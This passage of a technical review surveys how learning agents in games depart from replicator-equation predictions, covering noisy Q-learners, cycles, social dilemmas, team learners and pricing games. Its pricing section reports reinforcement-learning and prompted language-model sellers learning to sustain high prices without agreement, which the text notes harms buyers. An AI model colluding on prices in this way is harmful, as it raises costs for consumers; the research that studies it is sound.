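Galla (2009), in *Intrinsic noise in game dynamical learning*, simulated two players who keep a score $A_i$ for each action and favour actions with higher scores:

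$$A_i\leftarrow(1-\lambda)A_i+\frac1N\sum_{t=1}^{N}a_{i,j(t)},\qquad x_i=\frac{e^{\beta A_i}}{\sum_k e^{\beta A_k}}$$

Here $a_{i,j(t)}$ is what action $i$ would have earned against the opponent's move in round $t$, and $\lambda$ is the rate at which the player forgets. When $\lambda = 0$, this is the exponential-weights rule, which approaches the replicator equation when $\beta$ is small. With forgetting, the rule has the same rest points as softmax Q-learning with inverse temperature $\beta/\lambda$.

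Galla used payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 and set $\beta=0.5$. With these values, the predicted cooperation rates are about 10, 23 and 30 percent for forgetting rates of 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75. Learners with batches of ten fluctuated around these levels, and the average of 1,000 runs followed the deterministic path. The fluctuations shrink in proportion to $1/\sqrt N$, where $N$ is the batch size. At a forgetting rate of 0.5, the update rule implies a standard deviation of about 1.4 percentage points for $N=10$ and 0.14 points for $N=1{,}000$.

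Even a batch of one does little harm in a game like this. Pangallo, Sanders and colleagues simulated experience-weighted attraction learning, a family of rules that includes Galla's and that economists have fitted to human play (*A taxonomy of learning dynamics in 2 × 2 games*, 2017). When one action dominates and players do not forget too fast relative to $\beta$, they end up close to the pure equilibrium and stay there. Both then repeat the same move almost every time, so a single observation is rarely misleading. Players who forget quickly end up nearer to random play, and their paths are much more irregular.

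### Cycles around a predicted rest point

The mismatch is larger in the repeated game simulated in *Cycles of cooperation and defection in imperfect learning* (Galla, 2011). Players choose among three strategies for ten-round matches. Those who choose tit-for-tat lose 0.8 from their payoff in each match because the strategy is more complicated to play.

| Payoff per round to the row player | Against always cooperate | Against always defect | Against tit-for-tat |
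|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate earns | 3 | 0.1 | 3 |
| Always defect earns | 5 | 1 | 1.4 |
| Tit-for-tat earns | 2.92 | 0.83 | 2.92 |

Without forgetting, the deterministic path leads to "always defect". With $\beta=0.1$ and $\lambda=0.01$, forgetting keeps all three strategies in use, and the path spirals into a rest point with about 52 percent tit-for-tat, 31 percent "always cooperate" and 16 percent "always defect".

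Simulated learners with batches of ten never settled at the rest point. They spiral back towards it after sampling errors push them away, but new errors arrive before they reach it, which produces a lasting cycle of cooperation and defection. In a linear approximation of Galla's rule near the rest point, each cycle lasts roughly 230 updates. The probability of playing "always defect" has a standard deviation of about 4.5 percentage points at a batch size of $N=10$ and 0.45 points at $N=1{,}000$.

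The mean of 100 runs with batches of ten closely followed the deterministic path even though individual runs kept cycling, because the runs were at different stages of the cycle. A plot of the mean alone would make the learners appear to have settled.

The cycles continued when Galla let the two players update at separate random times, but they depend on what the players know. Under the rule above, a player learns what every action would have earned. When Galla gave less weight to the payoffs of actions not taken, the cycles continued at weights of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7 but stopped when the weight was low enough. Most reinforcement-learning agents see only the reward for the action they took, so these cycles may not appear in them.

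Large steps can cause cycles without any noise. If $\beta$ and $\lambda$ increase together, the rest point stays where it is, but in this game it becomes unstable when $\beta$ reaches about 1.4. Larger batches shrink cycles caused by noise but not those caused by large steps, so a researcher can tell the two apart by varying $N$.

### When noise changes the outcome

Noise can also determine which strategy prevails. With $\beta=0.01$ and $\lambda=0.0001$, Galla's deterministic path ends close to "always defect". In 400 runs of 100,000 steps, learners with large batches mostly defected, as predicted, but those with small batches mostly played tit-for-tat. The payoff gap that keeps defection in place is small, since tit-for-tat earns only 0.17 less per round than defection against a defector. Tit-for-tat becomes the better reply once the opponent plays it about 10 percent of the time.

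Geng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to cooperate in a changing world*, found a similar shift away from defection among Q-learners that remember the previous round. In their game, a cooperator gives up 1 so that the partner gains 5. The learners start out defecting, a stable state in the deterministic equations. In 100 runs with batches of 64 and a learning rate of 0.1, they typically moved to win-stay, lose-shift. Exploration started at 100 percent and fell to 1 percent, so sampling noise may not be the only cause.

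A stag hunt with exploration fixed at 10 percent isolates the effect of the batch better. Players earn 4 each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect, while a lone defector earns 2 and a lone cooperator 0. Runs that started in defection reached cooperation sooner with smaller batches. For rare exploration and large batches, Geng and colleagues derive how the rates of leaving each state depend on $N$ and the learning rate $\alpha$:

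$$\text{leave defection}\sim e^{-\frac{N}{\alpha}\left(\frac{P-S}{R-S}\right)^2},\qquad \text{leave cooperation}\sim e^{-\frac{N}{\alpha}\left(\frac{R-T}{T-P}\right)^2}$$

The squared fractions are 1/16 and 4 in this game. Both waits grow exponentially with the batch size, but the exponent for leaving cooperation is 64 times as large. Noise helps cooperation here because of the payoffs, and may not help in other games.

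In hawk-dove, noise breaks the symmetry between learners that start out the same. *Fixation and escape times in stochastic game learning* (Realpe-Gomez, Szczesny and colleagues, 2011) simulated two learners that both started with a 10 percent probability of playing hawk, with $\beta=0.01$ and no forgetting. From equal starts, the deterministic path leads both learners to a probability of one half. The simulated learners followed this path at first, then drifted apart until one of them, at random, always played hawk and the other always played dove.

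Larger batches only postpone the split. In 100 runs for each batch size $N$, the time until both players had settled on a pure strategy grew with the logarithm of $N$. Under the linear theory, each tenfold increase in $N$ adds about 460 updates. By contrast, a single population of $N$ agents that copy one another stays near the even mix for a time that grows exponentially with $N$. Forgetting can hold the learners at one half only if $\lambda$ exceeds $\beta/4$.

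The same thing happens in a larger group. Realpe-Gomez and colleagues connected ten players so that each had three neighbours, and made contributing worthwhile only when no neighbour contributed. The deterministic path leads every player to contribute half the time if they all start alike. Learners with batches of ten instead settled into fixed roles, with some always contributing and others never contributing. The replicator equation can also produce such roles if the players start with slightly different probabilities, so the prediction fails because it assumes that they start and stay exactly alike.

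### Chaos and several stable outcomes

In games like matching pennies, learning can become chaotic, so tiny differences in the starting point grow exponentially. Pangallo and colleagues found chaos in deterministic learning with only two actions per player. The chaos persisted at $N=1$ for small forgetting rates, although noise blurred the boundaries between chaotic and regular settings.

*Dynamics of Multi-Agent Actor-Critic Learning in Stochastic Games* (Geng, Barfuss and colleagues, 2026) compared simulated actor-critic learners with deterministic equations in the two-state version of matching pennies. When the players ignored future rewards, their probabilities followed closed loops. At a discount factor of $\gamma=0.5$, the paths were more intricate, but the simulation stayed close to the prediction. At $\gamma=0.95$, it followed the prediction at first and then diverged. A second solution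 of the equations, started 0.001 away from the first, also diverged from it, so the equations may describe the learning correctly and still be useless for forecasting a particular run over a long time.

Geng and colleagues then added entropy regularization, a bonus for keeping choices random. For each setting, they show ten runs from random starting points, all of which converged to equal probabilities.

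They also studied a prisoner's dilemma with a prosperous and a degraded state. A cooperator gives up $c$ to give the partner $b_1$ in the prosperous state or a smaller benefit $b_2$ in the degraded state. The next round is in the prosperous state if both players cooperate and in the degraded state otherwise. Without the entropy bonus, the equations have three stable outcomes.

| What both players do | When it is stable |
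|---|---|
| Always defect | Always |
| Cooperate only in the prosperous state | $\gamma>c/b_1$ |
| Always cooperate | $\gamma>c/(b_1-b_2)$ |

The second condition compares the payoffs from cooperating and defecting in the prosperous state. A player who keeps cooperating earns $(b_1-c)/(1-\gamma)$ in total, while one who defects earns $b_1$ once and nothing afterwards, because both players then defect in the degraded state forever. The third condition concerns a single defection, which saves the player $c$ now but lowers the next round's benefit from $b_1$ to $b_2$, a discounted loss of $\gamma(b_1-b_2)$.

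With $b_1=5$, $b_2=2$ and $c=1$, all three outcomes are stable when $\gamma$ is above one third, and the starting probabilities determine which one learners reach. With a moderate entropy bonus, learners no longer get stuck in defection and reach a mostly cooperative outcome from any start, though they still sometimes defect at random. Too large a bonus makes them play almost at random. Sampling noise may have a similar effect. Using the same payoffs, Geng, Chen and colleagues found that Q-learners started in defection consistently learned to cooperate in both states.

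### A border for Q-learners with memory

Schaefer (2023), in *On the Emergence of Cooperation in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, looked for a general rule about which payoffs let learners cooperate in an ordinary repeated prisoner's dilemma. The comparisons above don't show this. The study simulated 150,000 combinations of payoffs, discount factors and learning settings. For each combination, 100 pairs of Q-learners played for a million rounds. Each learner remembered one round and chose the action with the highest estimated value, except in a fraction $\varepsilon$ of rounds, when it chose at random.

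Schaefer's rule uses the replicator equation for two strategies, "always defect" and grim trigger, which cooperates until the first defection and then defects forever. The flow between them resembles a ball rolling down from a hilltop at the threshold $x^*$. On one side is a valley at full cooperation, and on the other a valley at full defection. A potential function, minus the integral of the flow, gives the heights. Let $H_C$ and $H_D$ be the drops from the hilltop to full cooperation and to full defection. Integrating the two-strategy flow gives

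$$\frac{H_C}{H_D}=\frac{(1-x^*)^3(1+x^*)}{(x^*)^3(2-x^*)}$$

Schaefer found that cooperative strategies begin to appear when this ratio reaches

$$\frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}\,K(\alpha)\,\varepsilon$$

where $K(\alpha)$ is a correction that Schaefer fitted to the simulations. It rises from about 31 at a learning rate of 0.01 to about 1,400 at 0.1. Schaefer presents the ratio as more informative than the threshold, but by the formula above it is the threshold on another scale. The additional information comes from the discount factor and the learning settings.

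The border is therefore the largest basin of defection that still allows cooperation. The calculation for $\gamma=0.9$ follows.

| Learning rate | Exploration rate | Largest defection basin that allows cooperation |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.01 | 40% |
| 0.05 | 0.05 | 14% |
| 0.10 | 0.10 | 7% |

The same payoff table can lead to cooperation between slow learners that rarely explore and to defection between fast learners that explore often. The replicator equation alone gives the same threshold for both pairs.

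Schaefer tested the border only for constant learning and exploration rates between 0.01 and 0.1. The border is sharp when $\gamma+r-1$ exceeds about 0.5, where $r=(R-P)/(T-P)$. With the usual payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, $r$ is 0.5, so no discount factor below 1 meets this condition. Even where the border is sharp, the ratio at the fitted border typically differs from the ratio at the observed border by a factor of three to four. The border held for both pessimistic and optimistic starting estimates, although pessimistic learners cooperated less. Schaefer also compares the border with human choices.

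Schaefer describes the approach as exploratory and does not derive the border from the learning rule. The strategies that emerge also differ from the two in the replicator equation. Cooperative pairs mostly play win-stay, lose-shift or cooperate unconditionally, and some alternate between mutual cooperation and mutual defection. Schaefer counts all of these as cooperative but excludes pairs that play grim trigger, because they never recover from a mistake. The potential function therefore predicts roughly where cooperation starts but does not describe the path the learners take.

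### Cooperation from too little exploration

Some of the cooperation between Q-learners may result from errors in their estimates. Geng, Chen and colleagues show that Q-learners can keep cooperating even in a one-round game where defection always has the higher payoff. In this game, a cooperator loses $c$ and its partner gains $b$. The effect requires optimistic starting estimates and an exploration rate below $1-\sqrt{c/b}$, or 29 percent for $b=2$ and $c=1$.

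The analysis assumes that both learners always have the same estimates. While they mostly cooperate, an occasional defection earns a high payoff, and the estimate for defecting slowly rises. Once it passes the estimate for cooperating, both learners switch to defection. Their payoffs are then low, so the estimate for defecting quickly falls and both switch back. Neither learns that it would gain by defecting alone. With $b=2$, $c=1$ and 1 percent exploration, cooperation is the preferred action 99.5 percent of the time, whereas the replicator equation predicts that cooperation disappears.

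More exploration removes this false cooperation, whereas win-stay, lose-shift in the repeated game gives each player an incentive to cooperate. The cooperation between Schaefer's unconditional cooperators looks more like the false kind, since either partner would gain by defecting.

### Learning to choose among strategies

The learners in *Learning to cooperate in a changing world* come closest to the population model when they choose among whole strategies. Geng, Chen and colleagues gave each agent 100 reactive strategies, each defined by the probability of cooperating after the partner cooperated and the probability of cooperating after the partner defected. Four lie close to the extremes, such as "always defect" and tit-for-tat, and the other 96 are random. An actor-critic rule adjusts how often an agent uses each strategy.

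When the agents started from equal probabilities, "always defect" spread first. Tit-for-tat replaced it, followed by a generous version that forgives 24 percent of defections. Finally, the agents entered a lasting cycle among the generous strategy, "always cooperate" and a strategy that does roughly the opposite of the partner's last move. Cooperation stayed close to 100 percent throughout the cycle.

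Someone who looked only at the early part of the simulation would have concluded that defection wins. The result also depends on which strategies are included, since a table with only the four extreme strategies would have left out the generous one. Geng, Chen and colleagues reward each strategy with the calculated average payoff it would earn in long matches against the present mix, so the agents follow a replicator-like equation without having to estimate payoffs from a few matches. The simulation therefore shows what replicator learning does with a large set of strategies, but doesn't test how well noisy learners would follow the equation.

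### Learners that do not copy

Other learning rules can follow different paths on exactly the same payoffs. Zhang, Stella and Barreiro Gomez (2025), in *Experience-replay Innovative Dynamics*, built learners on three rules that can introduce strategies nobody is using. One is the Brown–von Neumann–Nash rule:

$$\dot x_i=[u_i-\bar u]_+-x_i\sum_j[u_j-\bar u]_+$$

The bracket $[z]_+$ equals $z$ when $z$ is positive and zero otherwise. If everyone cooperates in the one-round prisoner's dilemma, the replicator equation leaves the population unchanged, but under this rule defection enters at a rate of 5 − 3 = 2. Under another rule, the Smith rule, players compare their own strategy with each alternative and switch at a rate proportional to the gain.

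These rules are harder than the replicator equation to approximate from single rewards. If two actions have the same average reward, a lucky reward counts as a positive advantage and an unlucky one as zero, so noise alone can make switching look better. Zhang and colleagues therefore have the learner average its rewards over the last $K$ rounds. They prove that the learner's path approaches the Brown–von Neumann–Nash path as $K$ grows, provided the learning rate is so small that behaviour hardly changes within those rounds.

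In standard rock-paper-scissors, replicator paths match the equilibrium only on average, while Brown–von Neumann–Nash paths converge to it. Zhang and colleagues changed the game every 3,000 steps by making a different one of the three match-ups worth six times as much as the others. The Brown–von Neumann–Nash path adjusted quickly each time, but the averaged replicator path adjusted slowly because the average still included all the earlier steps. After the first change, the old equilibrium's weight in the average would take 27,000 more steps to fall to one tenth.

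### From small tables to neural networks

All of these learners store a separate number for each action or strategy in each situation. Geng, Barfuss and colleagues chose this form because the equations for a neural network would depend on its architecture. Galla's $1/\sqrt N$ law covers only errors in sampling the opponent's moves. Larger batches would not remove differences caused by a network's initial weights or by the parameters it shares between situations.

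A researcher who trains networks usually cannot list every strategy the networks might learn, so a network may leave the predicted path because a strategy is missing from the table. Noise or a large step could also be the cause. The small games suggest three tests. Repeating the training with larger batches tests for noise, and lowering the learning rate tests for large steps. More exploration tests whether cooperation rests on poor estimates, although too much can also break up real cooperation. If the agents still leave the path after all three changes, the researcher should measure a new table from saved checkpoints.

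## Experiments with trained reinforcement-learning agents

Researchers who build a payoff table for trained networks have to decide which networks count as cooperators. In *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017) classified them by the conditions in which they had trained.

A sequential social dilemma is a game of many steps in which cooperation and defection are policies instead of single moves. It must have separate sets of cooperative and defecting policies whose average payoffs meet the conditions for a social dilemma. The reason to defect can be greed ($T>R$), fear ($P>S$) or both.

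### Gathering and Wolfpack

In Gathering, two agents move around a grid and earn 1 point for each apple they collect. Apples grow back after a set time. Each agent can also fire a beam, and an agent hit twice disappears from the game for a while. A hit earns no points, so the only reason to fire is to collect apples without competition.

In Wolfpack, two wolves chase a prey. When one of them touches it, every wolf within a certain radius gets a reward, and the reward is larger if both are close.

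Each agent was a deep Q-network, a neural network that estimates the value of each possible action, and learned independently from its own rewards. In Gathering, agents trained for 40 million steps used the beam more when apples were scarce and a hit removed the rival for longer. In Wolfpack, a larger group bonus or capture radius led to more joint captures.

Leibo and colleagues formally define cooperators and defectors by a measure of behaviour, such as how often an agent fires, but in the experiments they sorted policies by training conditions. In Gathering, cooperators were the policies trained with plentiful apples and short removals, and defectors were those trained with scarce apples and long removals. In Wolfpack, cooperators were trained with high values of the bonus and radius, and defectors with low values. The researchers then drew policies from both groups, had them play an episode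 in each combination, and entered the rewards in a 2 × 2 table, repeating this until the averages settled. They made a separate table for each setting of the environment.

Leibo and colleagues plotted each payoff table by its greed, $T-R$, and its fear, $P-S$. These are the two payoff differences in the two-strategy formula, with the sign of the first reversed, so they determine where the replicator flow leads.

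| Type of table | Greed | Fear | Where the flow leads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | Positive | Positive | The defecting policies take over |
| Chicken | Positive | Negative | A stable mix with a share $\frac{S-P}{(S-P)+(T-R)}$ of cooperators |
| Stag hunt | Negative | Positive | Cooperation if its share starts above $\frac{P-S}{(P-S)+(R-T)}$, otherwise defection |

In Gathering, most of the tables that met the conditions for a social dilemma were prisoner's dilemmas. Fear arises in this game because two aggressive agents take turns removing each other, so each gets some time alone with the apples, while a peaceful agent facing an aggressive one gets none. Wolfpack produced all three types of social dilemma.

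The classification comes from Leibo and colleagues. They did not run the replicator equation, so the last column shows what the equation implies for a population that copies these policies.

### Selecting policies and training them further

The replicator dynamics for such a payoff table describe what happens when operators choose between networks that have already been trained. Further training can produce a network that belongs in neither row, as the theory of single learners implies.

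Suppose a Wolfpack payoff table is a stag hunt and most of the population cooperates. The replicator dynamics then lead to full cooperation, because a lone hunter gets a lower payoff than a cooperator. But a cooperator that keeps training can learn policies that are not in the table. It might learn to stay inside the capture radius while its partner chases the prey. If this gives it a higher payoff, the cooperators may stop cooperating, even though cooperation is an attractor of the dynamics for that table.

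Training runs by Leibo and colleagues give evidence that learning depends on more than the payoffs. The larger of two network sizes was more aggressive in Gathering but hunted alone less often in Wolfpack. They attribute this to the harder behaviour needing the larger network, since hitting a moving rival with a beam is harder than collecting apples, and hunting together is harder than hunting alone. Both games can produce a prisoner's dilemma table, for which the replicator equation predicts that defection takes over, but a larger network made defection more common in Gathering and less common in Wolfpack.

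In Gathering, the differences in aggression between environments appeared early in training and mostly persisted. When learning changed how often agents fired, they almost always fired more. This agrees with the direction of the replicator flow in a prisoner's dilemma, but it is weak support for the replicator equation because the agents were also learning to aim. A direct test would be to save the networks, compute the flow from their payoff table, resume training from several different pairings, and check whether aggression rises where the flow predicts that defectors will spread.

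Another option is to let agents keep learning during a match and to assign each row of the table to a learning method. The row then represents everything an agent does in the match, including how its behavior changes.

### Selfish learners and team learners

McAvoy, Kates-Harbeck and colleagues (2021), in *Evolutionary instability of selfish learning in repeated games*, let two learning rules compete in this way. Their learners are much simpler than deep networks. A strategy consists of five probabilities of cooperating, one for the first round and one for each possible outcome of the previous round. At each learning step, a learner tests a small random change to one of these probabilities and either keeps or rejects it.

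A selfish learner keeps the change if it raises the learner's own payoff. The alternative, "fairness-mediated team learning", has two goals. One is to raise the two players' total payoff, and the other is to reduce the difference between their payoffs. The learner picks the first goal with probability

$$\omega=\exp\left(-\frac{(\pi_X-\pi_Y)^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)$$

where $\pi_X$ and $\pi_Y$ are the players' present payoffs and $\sigma$ is the learner's tolerance for inequality. With $\sigma=0.1$, a team learner always pursues the total when payoffs are equal, does so 61 percent of the time when they differ by 0.1, and almost never when they differ by 0.3.

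McAvoy and colleagues' main example is a repeated prisoner's dilemma in which a cooperator loses 1 and the partner gains 2. Each player gets 1 per round from mutual cooperation and 0 from mutual defection. From random starting strategies, only about 6 percent of pairs of selfish learners ended in mutual cooperation, and nearly all the rest ended in mutual defection. When one player was a team learner, more than 99 percent of pairs reached mutual cooperation.

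Two selfish learners that start from complete defection never leave it, but a team learner can lead a selfish partner out of it. Payoffs are equal at first, so the team learner accepts changes that raise the total and begins to cooperate now and then. This lowers its own payoff, and the resulting inequality makes it favour changes that protect it from exploitation. It ends up cooperating mainly after the partner has cooperated. Once this reciprocity is strong enough, the selfish partner earns more by cooperating too.

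Rounding these outcomes gives an approximate long-run table:

| Payoff per round to the row learner | Against a selfish learner | Against a team learner |
|---|---|---|
| A selfish learner earns | 0.06 | 1 |
| A team learner earns | 1 | 1 |

Selfish learners can be invaded because they do badly against each other. A rare team learner meets almost only selfish learners and earns about 1, while selfish learners earn about 0.06 against each other. When the two types meet, the selfish learner earns at least as much as the team learner, but selfish learners still die out because the replicator equation compares average payoffs over the whole population.

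With $x$ as the share of team learners, the rounded table gives

$$\dot x\approx0.94\,x(1-x)^2$$

Team learners grow from 0.1 percent of the population to half in about 8 units of time, but take more than 100 further units to reach 99 percent. The last selfish learners disappear slowly because they mostly meet team learners, who cooperate with them. Team learning still meets the second condition for evolutionary stability, because both types earn the same against team learners, but team learners earn more against selfish learners than selfish learners earn against each other.

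Which learning rule spreads depends on how long the agents learn before their payoffs are compared. McAvoy and colleagues computed a separate payoff table for each number of learning steps and applied the replicator equation to it. With fewer than about 20 steps, selfish learning always spreads, because the team learner has lost payoff by cooperating early and its partner has not yet responded. With somewhat more steps, either rule can take over, depending on its starting share. After about 60 steps, team learning takes over from any starting share.

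The same pattern appears in other games in which selfish learners often get stuck.

| Repeated game | Efficient outcomes, two selfish learners | Efficient outcomes, one team learner | Long-run flow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma in the example | 6% | over 99% | Team learning takes over |
| Prisoner's dilemma where taking turns pays less than mutual defection | 3% | 20% | Team learning takes over |
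| Stag hunt where taking turns pays more than mutual defection | 63% | 90% | Team learning takes over |
| Snowdrift where mutual cooperation pays most | 25% | 98% | Team learning takes over |
| Snowdrift where taking turns pays most | over 99% | over 99% | Nearly neutral |

In the last game, two selfish learners reach an efficient but usually unequal outcome, in which the same player contributes every time. Only 22 percent of the pairs end with roughly equal payoffs. This inequality doesn't affect the replicator equation, because each selfish learner is equally likely to get the good or the bad role, and their average payoff is already as high as it can be.

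Both goals are necessary. In the main example, selfish partners exploited learners that pursued only the total, and learners that pursued only equality often ended up with equal but low payoffs. The comparison favours team learning in one respect, because McAvoy and colleagues tuned $\sigma$ for each game, mostly by choosing the value that gave the team learner the highest payoff against a selfish one. They report similar results with a single value of 0.25. The learners can also reliably determine whether a possible change would help, whereas a network in training has to estimate this from noisy rewards.

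Other researchers have applied the idea outside social dilemmas. For example, *Robust Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning Agents for Trading Markets* (Gao, Lui and Hernandez-Leal, 2021) treats each learning algorithm as a strategy in a trading market.

### A pricing game between pretrained sellers

Luo and colleagues combine the two designs. Each of their meta-strategies pairs a pretrained pricing policy with a rule for adapting it during the match. They ask whether sellers who choose these combinations for their own profit will end up colluding, which here means keeping prices high without an agreement.

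Two sellers set prices $p_1$ and $p_2$ at the same time in every round. When each unit costs 1 to make, the first seller's share of potential buyers and its profit are

$$d_1=\frac{e^{8-4p_1}}{e^{8-4p_1}+e^{8-4p_2}+1},\qquad r_1=(p_1-1)\,d_1$$

The 1 in the denominator stands for people who buy from neither. In the one-round equilibrium, each seller charges about 1.47 and earns 0.22. Their joint profit is highest at a price of about 1.92, where each earns 0.34. Cooperation between the sellers therefore harms buyers, who pay about 30 percent more, and the fraction who buy nothing rises from 6 to 27 percent.

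Luo and colleagues express outcomes on a collusion index, which is 0 percent at the competitive profit and 100 percent at the joint maximum.

Two measures describe a pretrained policy. Both use $V^{\pi\mid\pi'}(s)$, the discounted profit of policy $\pi$ against policy $\pi'$ from starting state $s$. A state is the pair of prices in the previous round. Averaging $V^{\pi\mid\pi'}(s)$ over all states gives $\bar V^{\pi\mid\pi'}$.

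- Paired cooperativeness is the pair of values $(\bar V^{\pi\mid\pi'},\bar V^{\pi'\mid\pi})$ for two policies that play each other. Policies that trained together usually both score high.
- Cooperative robustness is the pair $(\bar V^{\pi\mid b},\bar V^{b\mid\pi})$, where $b$ is a best reply to $\pi$. If several replies are equally good, $b$ is the one that is worst for $\pi$. Two high and similar values mean that even an opponent out for its own profit does best by keeping prices high. A low value for $\pi$ and a high one for $b$ mean that $\pi$ can be exploited.

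In the main experiments, Luo and colleagues generated 1,000 policies with Q-learning and categorized them by profit. "Colluding" policies are in the top third for profit with their training partner but in the bottom third against a best reply. "Robust colluding" policies are in the top third on both. "Less colluding" policies are in the bottom third with their partner and the middle third against a best reply. Combining each category with a learning rate of 0.5, 0.05 or 0.005, which this report calls fast, medium and slow, gave nine meta-strategies. A tenth started from random estimates and learned at the fast rate.

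Matches lasted 10,000 rounds, or about three months if sellers change prices every 15 minutes. Adaptation was essential because most pairs of separately trained policies earned less than the competitive profit when neither could adapt.

### Which combinations are in equilibrium

Several mixed equilibria can exist, and Luo and colleagues report the one that spreads its weight most widely.

| Setting | Mixed equilibrium |
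|---|---|
| Q-learning, equal costs, 10,000 rounds | 49% colluding and fast, 51% robust colluding at various rates |
| Q-learning, equal costs, 3,000 rounds | 83% robust colluding and slow, 17% less colluding and fast |
| Q-learning, unequal costs, seller with cost 1.0 | 76% robust colluding and slow, 24% colluding and slow |
| Q-learning, unequal costs, seller with cost 0.8 | 91% less colluding and slow, 9% less colluding and fast |
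| UCB, equal costs | 50% colluding, 50% robust colluding, both with an update weight of 0.5 |
| Language models, equal costs | 44% and 56% of two prompted agents |

**Q-learning.** The first setting also has a pure equilibrium in which every seller uses colluding policies with fast learning. Late in play, the collusion index reaches about 70 percent in the pure equilibrium and about 50 percent in the mixed one. Averaged over all 10,000 rounds, including the time sellers spend adjusting to each other, payoffs in the mixed equilibrium correspond to an index of roughly 35 percent.

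Shorter matches favour policies that are hard to exploit from the start. With 3,000 rounds, the equilibrium payoffs correspond to only about 20 percent. Pessimistic starting estimates have a similar effect. When sellers could choose between optimistic and pessimistic versions, the equilibrium contained only robust colluding policies with pessimistic estimates.

If one seller has a cost of 0.8 and the other a cost of 1, the low-cost seller competes and the high-cost seller protects itself. In equilibrium the high-cost seller earns about 0.19, compared with 0.17 under competition, and the low-cost seller earns about 0.36, compared with 0.31. The index is therefore still around 25 percent. Luo and colleagues conclude that collusion no longer persists, which is a stronger claim than these payoffs support. They contrast their result with an earlier study by Calvano and colleagues, which found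 an index of about 76 percent at an even larger cost difference when both sellers used the same algorithm settings.

**UCB.** The upper confidence bound method picks the price with the highest average reward so far plus a bonus for prices it has rarely tried. Pairs of UCB sellers colluded more than pairs of Q-learners, with an index of about two thirds between colluding policies, but most of these policies are easy to exploit. When Luo and colleagues added the Q-learner that starts from random estimates, the predicted equilibrium changed, as it did when a row was added to the AlphaGo tables. This Q-learner made up 48 percent of the new equilibrium mix, although it does not appear in the equilibria among Q-learners.

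**Language models.** The sellers here were prompted copies of GPT-5 mini, a small and now older model, which chose among four prices for 50 rounds. Luo and colleagues varied the strategic advice in the prompt and the record of earlier play that the model could read. Of six combinations, two made up the equilibrium:

- An "adaptive" agent had advice to predict the other seller's strategy and respond to it, along with a record of play against tit-for-tat.
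- An "experienced" agent had no strategic advice, but had a record of play against a robust colluding Q-learning policy.

An agent without advice or a record mostly charged the competitive price. After a long period of competition, the adaptive agent sometimes restored high prices by repeatedly trying them. But the experienced agent tended to keep charging the competitive price once the other seller had undercut it.

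### What a replicator reading adds

Luo and colleagues interpret their tables through equilibria and best-response graphs. In these graphs, an arrow is heavier the closer one meta-strategy comes to the highest possible payoff against another. The graphs show good replies to single opponents, but not the direction in which a mixed population moves or the share of colluders needed to tip it. The replicator equation gives both if the payoffs are precise enough.

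For Q-learners, the printed payoffs are not. The following table takes two meta-strategies from the equal-cost game of 10,000 rounds.

| Profit per round to the row seller | Against colluding, fast | Against robust colluding, slow |
|---|---|---|
| Colluding, fast | 0.28 | 0.24 |
| Robust colluding, slow | 0.28 | 0.24 |

To two decimals, a seller earns the same with either strategy, so every mix of the two is a rest point. But the other seller earns 0.04 more against the fast colluder, which is a third of the difference between competition and full collusion. A population could drift from an index of about 50 percent to about 17 percent without any seller earning less because of its own choice.

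The direction of the flow depends on digits that the table omits. Luo and colleagues put the standard errors near 0.0001, so the full data might be enough to determine the direction. However, the 4,000 runs behind each entry come from only 40 draws of policies with 100 starting states each, so the uncertainty about new policies is probably larger than these errors suggest.

The second column also shows that a category's name is a poor guide to how its members behave with unfamiliar policies. Slow robust colluders earn only 0.24 from each other, while slow "less colluding" policies earn 0.26. A robust policy supports high prices when its partner has found the best reply to it, but another pretrained policy with its own learned behavior may take a long time to find that reply.

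The language-model payoffs differ more. The agent with neither advice nor a record is called "blank" here.

| Profit per round to the row seller | Against adaptive | Against experienced | Against blank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive | 0.29 | 0.31 | 0.23 |
| Experienced | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.23 |
| Blank | 0.25 | 0.24 | 0.23 |

The adaptive and experienced agents are each the best reply to the other, as in Chicken, so a mix of the two is an attractor in a single population. The mix is one third adaptive agents when calculated from the rounded payoffs and 44 percent in the equilibrium from the full data. If two sellers each revised their own choice, one would instead end up using the adaptive agent and the other the experienced agent. This pattern is tentative because the payoff differences are only 0.01 to 0.02 per round, and the 95 percent margins that Luo and colleagues report for related quantities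 are about 0.009.

These payoffs suggest that collusion can spread in a competitive market from any starting share, which is the important point for buyers. All three types of agent earn 0.23 against blank agents, but against an adaptive agent, another adaptive agent earns 0.29 and a blank agent earns 0.25. A few adaptive newcomers would therefore gain whenever they met each other. However, rounding alone could hide a threshold as high as 25 percent, below which the adaptive agents would die out.

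Luo and colleagues drew again whenever they sampled the same policy twice or two policies that had trained together, so the diagonal entries describe sellers that trained separately. This suits their question about independent sellers, but if sellers spread a successful program by copying it, copies would often compete with each other. They found that partners from the same training run, or random policies with identical starting estimates, could exceed an index of 80 percent with little or no adaptation. A replicator model of exact copying would therefore need higher payoffs on the diagonal and would probably predict more collusion.

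### How adaptation changed the policies

Luo and colleagues also measured each policy again at the end of the match, which shows how further learning moves policies away from their original category. Colluding policies generally became harder to exploit, but robust colluding policies, which had seemed safest at the start, became easier to exploit, and more so at higher learning rates.

This does not invalidate the pricing table, because each row includes the adaptation rule and each payoff covers the whole match. But it does limit how far ahead one can predict from the table, since both the entries and the equilibrium change between 3,000 and 10,000 rounds. A seller that keeps its adapted policy also starts the next match with a different policy from the one in the table.

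The equilibrium also depends on the choice of learning rates. Luo and colleagues repeated the game with colluding and robust colluding policies at five rates between 0.3 and 0.7. Fast colluders still reached an index of 50 percent or more with each other, but they were no longer part of the equilibrium, which now consisted of robust colluding policies at rates of 0.3 and 0.5 and had an index of about 40 percent.

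### Ranking trained styles of play

*Ranking Joint Policies in Dynamic Games using Evolutionary Dynamics* applies a related evolutionary method to agents that work together. Two agents colour the blocks of a grid so that neighbouring blocks differ. The researchers trained one network for each of eleven styles, such as a preference for warm colours or for large blocks, by adding a reward for following the style. They trained each network alone, then ran every pair of styles together 5,000 times and scored the results without the style rewards.

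Agents did much better work when their styles were compatible. When one agent preferred warm colours and the other preferred cool colours, they broke the colouring rule 0.05 percent of the time, compared with 23 percent when both preferred cool colours.

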